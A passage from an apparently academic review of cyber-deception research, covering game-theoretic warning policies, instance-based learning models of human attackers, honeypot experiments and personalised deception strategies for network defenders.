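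Real payoffs are also hard to obtain. Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues (2019), in *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games under Partial Attacker Valuation Information*, call it unrealistic to assume that the two sides' interests are exactly opposed and that the defender knows the attacker's preferences perfectly, and their version of the game drops both assumptions. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) objects that the payoffs in such models are arbitrary numbers with no direct link to standard vulnerability scores or estimates of financial loss. If the payoffs are unrealistic, a policy that is optimal in the model can protect the wrong machines.

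### How people responded to the warnings

Cranford and colleagues tested peSSE on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid $1 plus a bonus of two cents per point, capped at $4.50. One group never saw a warning, a second played against peSSE, and a third played against peSSE with an extra line giving the percentage of the time that a computer's warning was false.

| Policy | Participants | Attack rate predicted for a rational player | Actual attack rate |
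|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| peSSE | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| peSSE, with the share of false warnings shown | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

People attacked far more often than the theory predicted, and more often than the 67% expected of a rational player who receives only truthful warnings. A rational player should never attack after a warning, but they did so about 72% of the time. They attacked at almost the same rate after true and false warnings, so they could not tell the two apart. The attack rate did not change significantly over the four rounds.

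However, the 33% prediction depends heavily on how the theory treats ties. Under peSSE, attacking after a warning is worth about the same as withdrawing (the game sets the value of attacking very slightly below zero), so players who ignored every warning lost almost nothing by doing so. As the theory implies, total scores did not differ between the three groups. The high attack rate is therefore poor evidence that people acted against their own interests, but it does show that a defender cannot rely on an indifferent attacker to withdraw.

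A defender could make obeying warnings clearly worthwhile by bluffing less. In the example with x = 0.4, lowering q from 0.44 to 0.3 would make an attack after a warning lose 0.9 points on average, but a rational attacker would then succeed in 42% of turns instead of 33%. People might not notice this expected loss, since telling them the exact share of false warnings made no difference.

### Comparison policies

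In *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, Cooney, Wang and colleagues tested other policies on people in the same game. They scored each policy by the expected number of attacks on unmonitored computers. By this measure, peSSE was significantly better than no warnings, but warning less often was better still.

Their simplest alternative gave three quarters as many warnings as peSSE. It cut true and false warnings in the same proportion, so a warning was as likely to be false as before. In the 90-turn example, it would give 27 true warnings and 18 false ones. Nine monitored turns would now pass without a warning, so an attacker who sees no warning could still be caught. A rational attacker would still gain 180 points but would succeed 36 times instead of 30, so the policy is worse than peSSE in theory. It did better against people because they obeyed warnings more often when they saw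 fewer of them. Fear of being caught on turns without a warning can hardly explain this, since people still attacked on more than 96% of those turns.

Cooney and colleagues also trained two machine-learning models, a decision tree and a neural network, on 17,786 responses to warnings, and used them to set a separate warning rate for each computer. Both policies did better than peSSE and the uniform cut. The neural-network policy tended to warn more often about unattractive computers and less often about tempting ones. A further policy adjusted only the share of false warnings, without accounting for how often people saw a warning. It warned too much and did worse than peSSE.

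Deception itself is best judged against a policy of purely truthful warnings, since its gain over no warnings might come from the true ones alone. Cranford, Lebiere and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Learning about Cyber Deception through Simulations*, but only with simulated attackers, who attacked in about 60 to 65% of turns under truthful warnings and just under 50% under peSSE. That favours deception, but the simulated attackers obeyed peSSE's warnings far more than real people later did.

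### What the policy achieved

Compared with no warnings, peSSE reduced the attack rate by 19 percentage points, less than a third of the 65-point fall that the theory implied. The attack rate on unmonitored computers, where attacks do the damage, fell to about 80%, but a rational player would have attacked only half of them. Players stole fewer points and lost fewer by being caught. The policy needs no extra analysts, so even a modest reduction is worth having if attackers cannot go elsewhere. They cannot in the game, because withdrawing ends the turn, but a real intruder who heeds a warning can try another machine a minute later.

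Some conditions of the experiment also favored the theory. Players saw every monitoring probability on the screen and had 100 turns to learn what warnings meant, whereas a real intruder would have to estimate the odds from a few encounters. But a wrong guess cost a player only a few cents, so the stakes were far lower than a real intruder's, as in the Tularosa study. Cranford and colleagues also ran the three versions at different times, so differences between the groups of volunteers may have contributed to the results.

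*Beyond Best Response* (2026) notes that models of deception in cyber-physical systems, such as power grids, assume an attacker who never errs, although the purpose of deception is to cause errors. The averages from the Insider Attack Game hide large differences between people. Almost half of those who received warnings attacked in more than 95% of turns, while others obeyed the warnings most of the time. Cranford and colleagues attribute much of the excess attacks to how people remember earlier wins and expectations. A defender would have to model this memory before setting the rate of false warnings.

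## Building a cognitive model of the attacker

An instance-based learning (IBL) model distinguishes between attackers by what each one remembers, whereas game theory treats attackers in the same situation alike. In the Insider Attack Game, for example, two players can face the same computer, odds and warning but choose differently because one lost points on the last turn and the other correctly ignored a false warning. Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues proposed the underlying theory in 2003 and first used it to simulate people running a water purification plant. The theory takes its memory equations from ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking.

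### From memories to a choice

*SpeedyIBL* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2021) sets out the theory as a single procedure. The theory's basic unit is an instance, which records the situation, action and outcome of one experience. For a player who ignored a warning and lost 5 points, the instance would be "warning shown, attacked, −5".

When the player faces a new decision, the model first calculates the activation of each instance, which measures how easily the player can recall it:

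A = ln(Σ age^−d) + M × S + noise

The first term covers recency and frequency. Age is the number of turns since the experience, and the sum includes every time the same thing happened. The decay, d, sets the speed of forgetting. It is usually 0.5, so an experience four turns old adds half as much to the sum as one from the previous turn.

S is the similarity between the past situation and the present one, which is zero for an exact match and falls below zero as the two differ. M, the mismatch penalty, sets how much a difference matters and is usually 1. The noise is a random number, drawn again for each instance at each decision, because people do not recall the same things every time. Its scale, σ, is usually 0.25.

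The model then turns activation into a probability of retrieval, comparing all the instances that involve the same action:

P = e^(A/τ) / Σ e^(A/τ)

When the temperature, τ, is low, the most active memory gets nearly all the weight, and raising τ spreads the weight more evenly. Modellers often set τ to σ√2, or about 0.35.

Finally, the model averages the remembered outcomes, x, weighted by these probabilities. The result is the blended value of the action:

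V = Σ P × x

The simulated player takes the action with the highest blended value. In the Insider Attack Game, withdrawing always scores zero, so the player attacks whenever the value of attacking is above zero. The model then stores the outcome as a new instance, or adds a new date to the existing instance if the same thing has happened before. When a result arrives several moves late, as it can in a real intrusion, the model must divide credit or blame among the earlier moves. A beginner has no instances, so the modeller supplies starting values. High starting values make the simulated player explore.

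### A worked example

Suppose an attacker has ignored a warning twice, winning 5 points three turns ago and losing 5 points one turn ago. Decay is 0.5, noise is 0.25 and both situations match the present one exactly. Without the random term, the win has an activation of ln(3^−0.5), or −0.55, and the loss has an activation of ln(1), or 0. The retrieval weights are then about 0.17 for the win and 0.83 for the loss, so attacking is worth about −3.3 points and the attacker withdraws.

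If ten turns pass without a new instance, the two memories are 13 and 11 turns old and almost equally easy to recall, and the value of attacking has risen to about −0.6. The last two rows of the table add a second win, five turns before the first decision. The last column shows how often the attacker would attack with the random term restored.

| Memories of ignoring a warning | Weight of winning | Weight of losing | Value of attacking | Chance of attacking |
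|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won 3 turns ago, lost 1 turn ago | 0.17 | 0.83 | −3.3 | 18% |
| The same, ten turns later | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.6 | 44% |
| Won 5 and 3 turns ago, lost 1 turn ago | 0.52 | 0.48 | +0.2 | 52% |
| The same, ten turns later | 0.84 | 0.16 | +3.4 | 83% |

A false warning is therefore safest soon after the attacker has lost points to a true one. The extra influence that loss has from being recent fades within a few turns, and the attacker then goes by whichever outcome has happened more often. By that point, an attacker with one win and one loss is close to indifferent about attacking, while one with two wins and one loss is likely to attack.

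A false warning damages the defender's credibility only when the attacker attacks anyway, because an attacker who withdraws never learns that the computer was unmonitored. Once a bluff has been exposed this way, the defender should hold back further false warnings until a true one has led to a new loss for the attacker.

This advice depends on the parameters. With a temperature of 1, the first two values would be −1.3 and −0.2, so the loss would deter the attacker less from the start. A fixed spacing rule also creates a pattern. If most warnings just after a capture are false, a careful attacker can learn to ignore those warnings.

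### How well the model matched players

In Cranford and colleagues' version for the Insider Attack Game, a simulated attacker calculates the value of attacking each of the six computers and selects the one with the highest value. The attacker then either sees a warning or doesn't, and recalculates the value from that alone. Cranford and colleagues left the computer's reward, penalty and monitoring probability out of this second calculation because the message on the screen hides them.

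Each simulated attacker started with five practice turns and two memories representing the instructions. One memory was a 10-point win without a warning, and the other was a 5-point win despite a warning. The temperature was 1, and a mismatch between "warning" and "no warning" scored −2.5, which cuts a memory's weight to about a twelfth. Cranford and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated attackers against each warning policy and compared their attack rate on every turn with the human players' rate.

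| Human players | Simulated attackers | Typical error (percentage points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | No warnings | 2 | −0.19 |
| peSSE warnings | peSSE warnings | 4 | 0.72 |
| peSSE, told the share of false warnings | Used that share | 13 | 0.85 |
| peSSE, told the share of false warnings | Ignored that share | 4 | 0.80 |

The model did well with peSSE, the warning policy derived from game theory. The typical error fell from 6 points in the first round to 3 in the last, so the model was weakest at the start, when players had little experience. The simulated attackers in the third row attacked much too seldom, even though their behaviour rose and fell closely with that of humans, so a high correlation is not enough to show that a model fits. The version that ignored the share of false warnings came far closer, which suggests that people ignored it too.

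Cranford and colleagues kept most parameters at their usual ACT-R values instead of tuning them to the players, which makes the fit more impressive. But the 4-point error is not a pure prediction, because they changed the model's structure after seeing human data. An earlier version used the computer's details at the second step, and they dropped these partly because people's choices did not reflect them.

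The model also reproduced the variation between people, from those who attacked on about a fifth of turns to the large group who almost always attacked. The simulated attackers were not given different personalities. Small random differences in recall led them to make different choices and so have different experiences. But matching this variation does not identify which kind of attacker is on the network. In another experiment with the same game, about 45% of participants seemed to ignore the warning, and a model without the warning matched them well.

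### Remembered expectations and confirmation bias

Ignoring a warning in the game worked about half the time, yet people did it nearly three quarters of the time. The model reproduces this gap by storing two instances after each attack decision, the result the player expected and the result that followed. Recency and frequency alone do not produce the gap.

In the worked example, the attacker's only experience of ignoring a warning before the loss was a win of 5, so they expected another 5. If that expectation enters memory alongside the loss, it partly offsets the loss. The value of attacking on the next turn is then about +0.5 instead of −3.3, so the attacker tries again.

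In *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) ran the model without stored expectations. Its average attack rate was about 49%, compared with about 79% for people and the full model. The researchers call the effect of stored expectations a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to a belief despite evidence against it. This bias can also reduce attacks, since a player who expects to lose withdraws, stores that expectation and withdraws again.

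A single capture may therefore not discourage a confident attacker. The comparison is good evidence that something makes people persist, but weaker evidence that stored expectations are the cause, because players lost almost nothing by ignoring warnings.

### What attackers know and stand to lose

Players might also have persisted because they had nothing to lose at first. They started with zero points, and a negative total did not reduce their pay. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with 396 people in *What Attackers Know and What They Have to Lose*. Half started with 100 points, worth one cent each, and the other half started with none but received a $1 base payment instead. Within each half, only some players saw the monitoring probabilities.

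Starting with 100 points to lose made little difference overall (p = 0.333). Among players who could see the monitoring probabilities, those who started with points withdrew more often in the first two rounds but not in the last two, by which time the others had probably earned points of their own to protect. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the change in the effect across rounds was not statistically significant (p = 0.075).

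Hiding the monitoring probabilities reduced attacks slightly (p = 0.044). The theory predicts the opposite, since a rational player would use the probabilities to attack less. Attacks fell because players who couldn't see the probabilities chose computers with high rewards and low penalties. The defender monitored those computers most, so these players saw more warnings and withdrew more often.

The IBL model predicted attack rates with an error of 4 to 5 percentage points in three of the four groups and 7 in the fourth, where players had neither the probabilities nor any starting points. But without the probabilities, people changed their targets, while simulated attackers kept choosing much the same computers. The model would therefore have predicted how often people would attack reasonably well, but a defender who used it to decide where to put a honeypot could easily have chosen the wrong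 place.

### Honeypot share and probing costs

Other researchers have applied IBL to games with honeypots. In *Modeling the Effects of Different Honeypot Proportions in a Deception-Based Security Game*, Katakwar, Aggarwal and Dutt (2023) gave 60 online volunteers a network of 20 web servers. In each of 29 rounds, participants could probe servers to learn which were real, then attack one server or none. Attacking a real server earned 10 points and attacking a honeypot lost 10. The replies to probes were false in 14 rounds, and participants did not know which.

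The researchers compared two versions of the model, one with decay, noise and starting values fitted to the human choices, and one with the usual decay and noise. Each error in the table is the sum of the mean squared deviations for the three possible choices.

| Share of honeypots | Attacked a real server | Attacked a honeypot | Did not attack | Error, fitted model | Error, usual values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
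| 25% | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0.026 | 0.061 |
| 50% | 45% | 44% | 11% | 0.039 | 0.088 |
| 75% | 18% | 61% | 21% | 0.030 | 0.084 |

People who attacked hit honeypots about as often as chance would predict. Their hit rates were 28%, 49% and 77%, close to the honeypots' share of the network. Probing could hardly have helped them, because the replies were false almost half the time. But as honeypots became more common, the share of people who did not attack rose from 2% to 21%. Katakwar and colleagues attribute this to memory, since attackers who face more honeypots remember more losses.

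The fitted model was typically off by 9 to 11 percentage points for each choice, compared with 14 to 17 for the model with the usual decay and noise. But with 20 people in each group, chance alone would shift the more common choices by about 10 points from round to round, so the fitted model may have matched some of this random variation as well as the behaviour. The comparison also doesn't clearly favour either version, because the model with the usual decay and noise used starting values tuned for the fitted model.

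The fitted parameters are hard to believe. With 75% honeypots, decay was 8.4, which would give an experience from two rounds ago about 1/340 of the weight of one from the last round in the activation sum. With 25% honeypots, the starting value of a honeypot was 86 points, although no attack in the game could earn more than 10. Katakwar and colleagues attribute the high decay to people relying on recent events. It could equally have come from fitting a memory parameter to behaviour that had other causes.

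A second study, Katakwar, Aggarwal and Dutt's *Understanding adversarial decisions for different probing-action costs in a deception game*, strengthens this suspicion. It modelled the decisions of 120 people who faced two real servers and two honeypots. One group lost no points for probing a honeypot, another lost 5 points each time, and a third faced a penalty that rose by 5 points with every repeat. The penalty had no significant effect on attacks. The groups attacked a honeypot in 44%, 43% and 40% of rounds respectively.

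The three groups behaved almost alike, but the fitted noise was 0.56 without a cost, 8.89 with the constant cost and 7.67 with the rising one. The fitted decay was 8.50 without a cost, 1.21 with the constant cost and 1.56 with the rising one. In every group, the fitted model had a smaller error than the model with the usual values, but parameters that vary this much between such similar groups are weak evidence of how people think.

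Sayed, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Influence of Different Types of Probing on Adversarial Decision-Making*, simulated the same three cost schemes. Their simulated attackers declined to attack in 20% of rounds without a cost, 22% with the constant cost and 26% with the rising one. The simulated attackers had five probes a round, while the human players had no fixed number, so the researchers could compare only the general pattern, not the error. The pattern is weak support because it appeared only after they raised the model's starting values.

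Penalizing reconnaissance may still deter real intruders, who can lose time or face a greater risk of discovery with each probe. Katakwar and colleagues paid participants in both studies a flat 50 rupees, with a prize draw for the top three scorers, so losing points cost most of them nothing.

### Other models and when to use them

IBL has several alternatives. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) notes that psychological experiments support each of the main models of bounded rationality, but that researchers disagree on which is closest to human behaviour. The choice of model depends largely on what the defender can observe.

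| Model | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance-based learning | A record of choices and results | The attacker chooses repeatedly and sees what happens |
| Prospect theory | Known odds and stakes | The attacker faces a single gamble with visible odds |
| Quantal response | Observed choices among similar targets | The defender must calculate a policy for many targets |
| Cognitive hierarchy | An estimate of how deeply attackers reason | The attacker expects decoys and tries to outguess the defender |
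| Theory-of-mind agent | A list of possible attacker types and their habits | The defender must infer one intruder's goals or biases |
| Neural network | Thousands of choices in the same task | Accurate prediction matters more than an explanation |

Prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and distort probabilities. An even chance of winning or losing 5 points is worth 0 points on average, but it feels like −2.5 points to someone who counts losses double. Such a person should obey warnings in the Insider Attack Game, but most players did not. Prospect theory can still fit this result if we assume that players with no points did not see early losses as losses, but the framing experiment gave that idea only limited support.

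Quantal response assumes that people usually pick better options but make mistakes, and that small mistakes are more common than large ones. The chance of attacking a target is proportional to e^(λU), where U is its expected value and λ measures how rational the attacker is. If λ is 1 and there are two targets, worth 3 points and 2 points, the attacker picks the 3-point target 73% of the time. If λ is zero, the attacker picks at random.

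A newer version, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), replaces the expected value with a weighted sum of features such as reward and risk, using weights estimated from observed choices. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* found that SUQR clearly outperformed the original version in a game about opportunistic crime. People weighed probabilities unevenly, but not in the way prospect theory predicts. A combination of the two approaches did better still.

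In its basic form, quantal response has no memory, so it cannot represent an attacker who learns. Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues (2016) studied such learning in *Adversaries Wising Up*, using a game in which players robbed metro stations while avoiding patrols. Some players kept returning to one station, usually among the most profitable, while others moved around and earned less. Over 50 attacks, more and more players settled on the best stations. When Abbasi and colleagues updated the quantal response models after every ten attacks, the models predicted about as well as IBL. A defender who already uses quantal response may therefore only need to refit it regularly.

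Cognitive hierarchy sorts people by how many steps ahead they reason. The simplest attacker targets the oldest-looking machine. The next suspects that the defender has made a honeypot look old, and avoids it. A third expects the defender to have foreseen this, and attacks the old machine. The model suits a first encounter with a suspicious attacker, when IBL has no experience to work with. But it does not explain how attackers learn, and a defender who misjudges the number of steps may place the decoy where the attacker will not look.

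A theory-of-mind agent is a defender's program that holds several models of the attacker and updates the probability of each as it observes their actions. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes one in which each model represents a different bias. The agent can also simulate how the attacker would respond to a planned defence. Suppose a biased attacker repeats a successful technique 80% of the time, an unbiased one repeats it 50% of the time, and both types are equally likely at first. After three repetitions in a row, the probability that the attacker is biased rises to about 80%. This estimate depends on the assumed repetition rates being accurate, and repeating a technique that works is often sensible even without bias.

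Neural networks can learn patterns that a fixed formula does not contain. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (Chen, Chirra and colleagues, 2024) compared two networks with IBL on 107,900 choices from the Insider Attack Game, half used for training and half for testing. One network was a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama, and the other was smaller. Both received each person's earlier choices and results, while IBL used a decay fitted to each person. Both networks predicted individual decisions better than IBL.

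The networks' advantage depended on having enough data. In a second task, 297 people judged whether emails were phishing, and the networks did worse when Chen and colleagues trained them on only the first ten emails from each person. After this brief training, every model except IBL became less accurate when it reached the last ten emails, which were of a different kind from the rest. Intrusions usually involve little data and unfamiliar situations, which favours IBL. Chen and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 without training it on the players, but it is now several generations old, so its results are a poor guide to what a current language model could do.

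### Recognising a bad model

A model can match attackers' average behaviour and still be useless. Against peSSE, a simulated attacker with an 80% chance of attacking on each turn would match the human average almost perfectly. However, fewer than one in 10,000 such attackers would attack on more than 95 of 100 turns, while almost half of the real players did. A defender should therefore compare the model with the whole spread of human behaviour, then test its predictions for each person on choices it has not seen.

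Accuracy on individual choices also needs a baseline. Always predicting "attack" would be correct 79% of the time against peSSE, so a cognitive model is useful only if it does better than this, especially in predicting when a person will withdraw.

The modeller can also test the model on a new table of rewards, penalties and monitoring probabilities. A model that has learned only that people prefer the third computer will fail when the computers change. The Insider Attack Game makes this easy to check because each round has six new computers. The modeller can fit the parameters on three rounds, predict the fourth without further adjustment, and compare the predicted targets and attack rate with the players' choices. If the best-fitting parameters differ widely from round to round, the model is probably describing the payoff table and not the person.

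Even a model that passes these tests may leave out the attacker's decision whether to engage with the target at all, which matters most for deterrence. Turner (2025), in *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception*, argues that most existing models assume the attacker has already committed to engaging. Turner proposes a model of this earlier decision and capture-the-flag experiments to test it. A defender can use a model like IBL to estimate which machine an intruder will attack next, but until such experiments succeed, the defender has much less basis for predicting whether a network full of decoys will make the intruder go elsewhere.

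## Adapting the deception to the individual attacker

The peSSE warning policy treats every player of the Insider Attack Game alike, although some usually obeyed warnings and others hardly ever did. A defender who could tell these players apart might bluff often to someone who still believes the warnings, and stop bluffing to someone who has just seen through a bluff. This requires a model of each player that is updated with what that player has experienced so far.

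### Model tracing

In model tracing, the defender runs a copy of the cognitive model alongside one attacker and corrects the copy's memory after every move. The technique comes from tutoring software, which uses it to follow where a geometry student goes wrong. Recall in an IBL model is partly random, so without these corrections the copy would soon make different choices from the attacker's, collect different experiences and diverge further.

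In the version that Cranford and colleagues designed for the Insider Attack Game, each turn has six steps.

1. The attacker selects a computer, and the defender checks whether an analyst is monitoring it.
2. The model calculates the value of attacking twice, once as if a warning had appeared and once as if it had not.
3. If nobody is monitoring the computer, the defender picks whichever signal (warning or silence) gives attacking the lower value, which makes withdrawal more likely. If an analyst is monitoring it, the defender picks the one that gives attacking the higher value, to tempt the attacker into a loss.
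4. The attacker attacks or withdraws, and sees the result.
5. The defender overwrites the model's newest memory with the attacker's actual choice and result.
6. The defender corrects the model's stored expectation, a step called knowledge tracing. Nobody can observe what the attacker expected, but the choice gives a clue. If the model expected a gain and the attacker withdrew, the defender replaces the expectation with the computer's full penalty. If it expected a loss and the attacker attacked, the defender replaces it with the full reward.

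Suppose an unmonitored computer has a reward of 6 and a penalty of 4, and the model's expected value for attacking it is +1 with a warning and +3 without. The defender shows a warning. The model predicts an attack because +1 is above zero, but the attacker withdraws. The defender records the withdrawal and changes the stored expectation from +1 to −4, which makes the model more likely to predict a withdrawal at the next warning.

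Cranford and colleagues first ran the tracing on the recorded choices of people who had played against peSSE, without changing any warnings. The model predicted 86 to 91% of decisions correctly, depending on the round, compared with 79% for always predicting "attack". A baseline that predicted each person's usual choice would be harder to beat, because it would nearly always be right about the many players who attacked almost every time.

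The model's predictions also matched the choices of 83% of players on the first turn, before it had data on any of their decisions. Much of its accuracy therefore seems to come from general patterns in how people play this game, and only a few percentage points from adapting to the individual player.

### A policy that alternates between lies and truth

Under step 3, as long as warnings discourage this attacker, the defender warns only about unmonitored computers and stays silent about monitored ones. Every signal is then false, so the attacker wins by attacking despite a warning and loses by trusting the silence. Eventually the model's two values cross, and the defender switches to signals that are all true until warnings discourage the attacker again. An intruder who noticed this pattern could take each signal to mean its opposite.

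Cranford and colleagues justify the rule with a short calculation. If the defender warns with probability w, and the attacker attacks with probability a after a warning and s after silence, the overall attack rate is

s + w(a − s)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives a = s, which is the basis for the rule that the defender should aim to make warnings and silence equally likely to provoke an attack. This does not show that the rule minimizes attacks, because the derivation treats a and s as fixed, and when they are fixed and equal, the attack rate is the same however often the defender warns. The better argument for the rule is that attackers learn, so a signal becomes less effective when the defender overuses it.

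The researchers tested this policy only on simulated attackers, who attacked 2.7 percentage points less often than real people had under peSSE. The simulated attackers also favoured heavily monitored computers, so fewer of their attacks did damage. Because this compares simulated attackers with real people, a slight bias in the model could produce a difference as small as 2.7 points.

Personalisation may have contributed nothing to this gain. Unlike peSSE, the policy adapts to the individual and sometimes gives no warning that a computer is monitored. Static policies can also withhold warnings, and Cranford and colleagues found that the personalised policy had no substantial advantage over static policies that do.

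### Restoring trust in warnings

Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, tested a simpler personalised policy on people. The policy divides the game into blocks of ten turns. In a truthful block, warnings appear only for monitored computers, so anyone who ignores one loses points. In a deceptive block, the defender follows peSSE. Everyone plays a truthful block first, to establish trust, and then a deceptive one.

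From then on, the defender weighs what it would lose and gain from another truthful block for this attacker. Let p be the estimated probability that the attacker attacks after a warning, with recent choices counting more. Let r be the number of turns left after the block, and d be how much a truthful block should reduce the attacker's willingness to ignore warnings.

Cost = 1/3 × 10 × (1 − p)

Benefit = 1/3 × r × d

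A truthful block allows extra attacks because the defender doesn't bluff for ten turns, but the trust it restores should prevent some later attacks. If p is 0.7 after 30 turns, the block allows one extra attack and 60 turns will remain after it, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the attacker's willingness by more than 5 percentage points. After 80 turns, the drop would have to be more than 30 points, so truthful blocks become rarer as the game goes on.

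For someone who attacks after every warning, p is 1 and the cost is zero, so the rule keeps sending truthful warnings that the person ignores.

| Policy | Attackers | Attack rate compared with people under peSSE | Attacks on unmonitored computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal chosen each turn by a traced model | Simulated | 2.7 points lower | Somewhat fewer |
| Truthful and deceptive blocks | 1,000 simulated | Lower after the first block | Clearly fewer |
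| Truthful and deceptive blocks | 99 people | Lower after the first block, but higher than in the simulation | Only marginally fewer |

The human result was disappointing. People ignored warnings more often than the simulated attackers did, so they received more truthful blocks. In those blocks, no bluff protects the unmonitored computers, so people had more chances to attack them freely.

About 44% of the participants attacked at least 95% of the time, even though nearly all their blocks were truthful. Against them, the policy did about as badly as giving no warnings. Cranford and colleagues write that most of them reported ignoring the warning, but in the breakdown of survey answers, almost 23% reported this and about another 10% reported that they always attacked. Others described habits such as moving to a new computer after a loss.

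The policy performed as predicted for the remaining 56%, which Cranford and colleagues take as evidence that it works for some people. But they grouped participants by attack frequency, so the group that attacked less was bound to look better protected. Participants who attacked almost constantly were also about as common as under peSSE, which suggests that the policy led few of them to attack less.

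Two details of the experiment make the effect of personalisation hard to judge. The earlier peSSE players had earned two cents a point and the new participants earned one, so the groups had different incentives. Attacks were also already lower in turns 11 to 20, before the policy began treating participants differently from one another. If the policy caused that early drop, it must have done so through its truthful start. A cleaner test would give each member of a control group the sequence of blocks that someone else's behaviour had produced. If the control group attacked as rarely as the group with personalised timing, fitting the timing to the individual would have added nothing.

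For people who ignore warnings, Cranford and colleagues suggest instead moving the analysts towards the computers each person prefers. Enough losses might then make the person start paying attention to the warnings. The defender would first have to recognise such a person. *Personalized Model-Driven Interventions for Decisions From Experience* could help with this, as it presents a way to inspect a traced model and estimate which features matter to an individual's decisions.

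Other simulations showed much larger gains. *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* cites work by Veksler and Buchler in which defences based on cognitive models thwarted 10 to 50% more attacks than those based on standard game theory. The gap between simulated and human results in the block experiment is a good reason not to rely on such figures.

### Masking and the preference for a sure thing

A defender can also adapt to a tendency that many attackers share, without tracking individuals. Aggarwal, Thakoor and colleagues (2020) looked for such tendencies by testing masking on people in *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception Using CyberVAN*. They compared disguises based on Schlenker and colleagues' optimal strategy, which assumes a rational attacker, with disguises assigned at random.

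The 30 participants had passed a test of basic security knowledge, and 15 faced each strategy. They used Nmap, a standard scanning tool, on a network of virtual machines in CyberVAN. In each of five rounds, they scanned 12 machines, then chose which one to attack and which exploit to use. The exploit worked only if it matched the machine's true configuration, and a successful exploit earned 2 to 15 points.

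Participants also received a table showing how many machines of each true type were behind each disguise. In one example, five machines looked like FreeBSD, but three were really Avaya gateways worth 6 points each and two were Ubuntu machines worth 5 each. Using the Avaya exploit on one of the five would earn 3/5 × 6 = 3.6 points on average, and using the Ubuntu exploit would earn 2/5 × 5 = 2.

People who faced optimal masking succeeded more often but scored fewer points than those who faced random masking. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.10 for successes and p = 0.43 for points). With 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it doesn't settle whether optimal masking works better.

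Participants did show a preference for certainty. In the first round against the optimal disguises, most attacked a Slackware machine that they were sure to break into, although it was worth only 2 points and had the lowest expected score of any choice. They often preferred likely successes in other rounds too, and earned less than a rational attacker would have in almost every round. A defender could exploit this preference by leaving worthless machines easy to identify and mixing the valuable ones with others, so that no exploit is sure to work on them. However, real intruders seldom know the odds as these participants did, so they may not recognise when an attack is certain to succeed.

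At this stage, Aggarwal and colleagues had no cognitive model of their participants. They planned to build an IBL model that would reproduce the participants' choices and generate large amounts of artificial attack data. Designers could then test many sets of disguises on simulated attackers and try only the most promising ones on human volunteers. Aggarwal and colleagues took up this combination of simulation and human experiments in *Designing effective masking strategies for cyberdefense through human experimentation and cognitive models* (2022). Such a model has to reproduce the participants' preference for the 2-point machine. If it simply maximised the expected score, designers would end up with the disguises they already had.

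### Moving honeypots in response to attacks

Defenders can adapt without modelling how the attacker thinks. In *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms*, Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues (2019) had people attack a network repeatedly while one of three algorithms placed the decoys. One algorithm never changed its strategy, and another followed a fixed solution from game theory. The third, a multi-armed bandit algorithm, adapted by favouring the choices that had worked so far while still testing the others.

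Gutierrez and colleagues found that people had the most difficulty learning to play against the bandit algorithm. The randomised game-theoretic strategy came second, according to a workshop version, *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior*. A personalised policy should therefore have to beat a bandit algorithm as well as a static policy, because the bandit needs no psychology and no separate model for each person. (A defence that is hard to learn does not necessarily prevent more thefts, so the comparison should measure both.)

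Gutierrez and colleagues also compared five models of how the participants learned. An IBL model and a modified form of Thompson sampling reproduced human behaviour best. Thompson sampling chooses each option about as often as it is likely to be the best one. The IBL model's success suggests that a defender could use it to simulate attackers for practice, even if a simpler algorithm places the honeypots.

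A network may also contain several intruders at once. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) proposes a defender that estimates each attacker's likely targets and strategy, updates the estimates after every observation and moves the honeypots accordingly. In computational experiments, the attackers' success rate fell to zero within a few rounds, and the method outperformed both random placement and a simple greedy rule. Human attackers might be harder to stop, since they can change their habits when they notice the honeypots moving.

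### When to change a deception

An adaptive defender also has to decide how long to keep using a deception. In *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*, Yang and Zhu (2025) propose a two-level model in which each deception has a limited useful life.

The lower level models the attacker's movement through the network. The attacker knows which machine they have reached but not which deception is active, and revises their beliefs after each move. A deception's "window of superiority" is the period in which the attacker's belief in the truth stays at or below a chosen threshold. The defender gains from the deception only during this window.

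Suppose an attacker initially sees a 10% chance that a set of files is fake, and each oddity in the files is three times as likely if they are fake. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's belief rises to 25% after one oddity, 50% after two and 75% after three. If the window closes when the belief passes a threshold of 50%, it closes after the third oddity. Yang and Zhu represent confirmation bias by mixing the attacker's old belief with the new one. With an equal mix, the belief rises to only 18%, 28%, 41% and 54% after successive oddities, so the window closes after the fourth.

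The upper level decides when to switch deceptions. The defender can switch only a limited number of times and can use each deception only once, because Yang and Zhu assume that an attacker who has recognised a trick will not fall for it again. The calculation starts at the last stage, where the outcome depends on how far the attacker has got, and works backwards. At each earlier stage, the defender compares the expected value of keeping the current deception with that of switching to the best unused one, and chooses the option with the higher value. This produces a playbook before the intrusion begins. During the intrusion, the defender recalculates only a few stages ahead from the attacker's current position.

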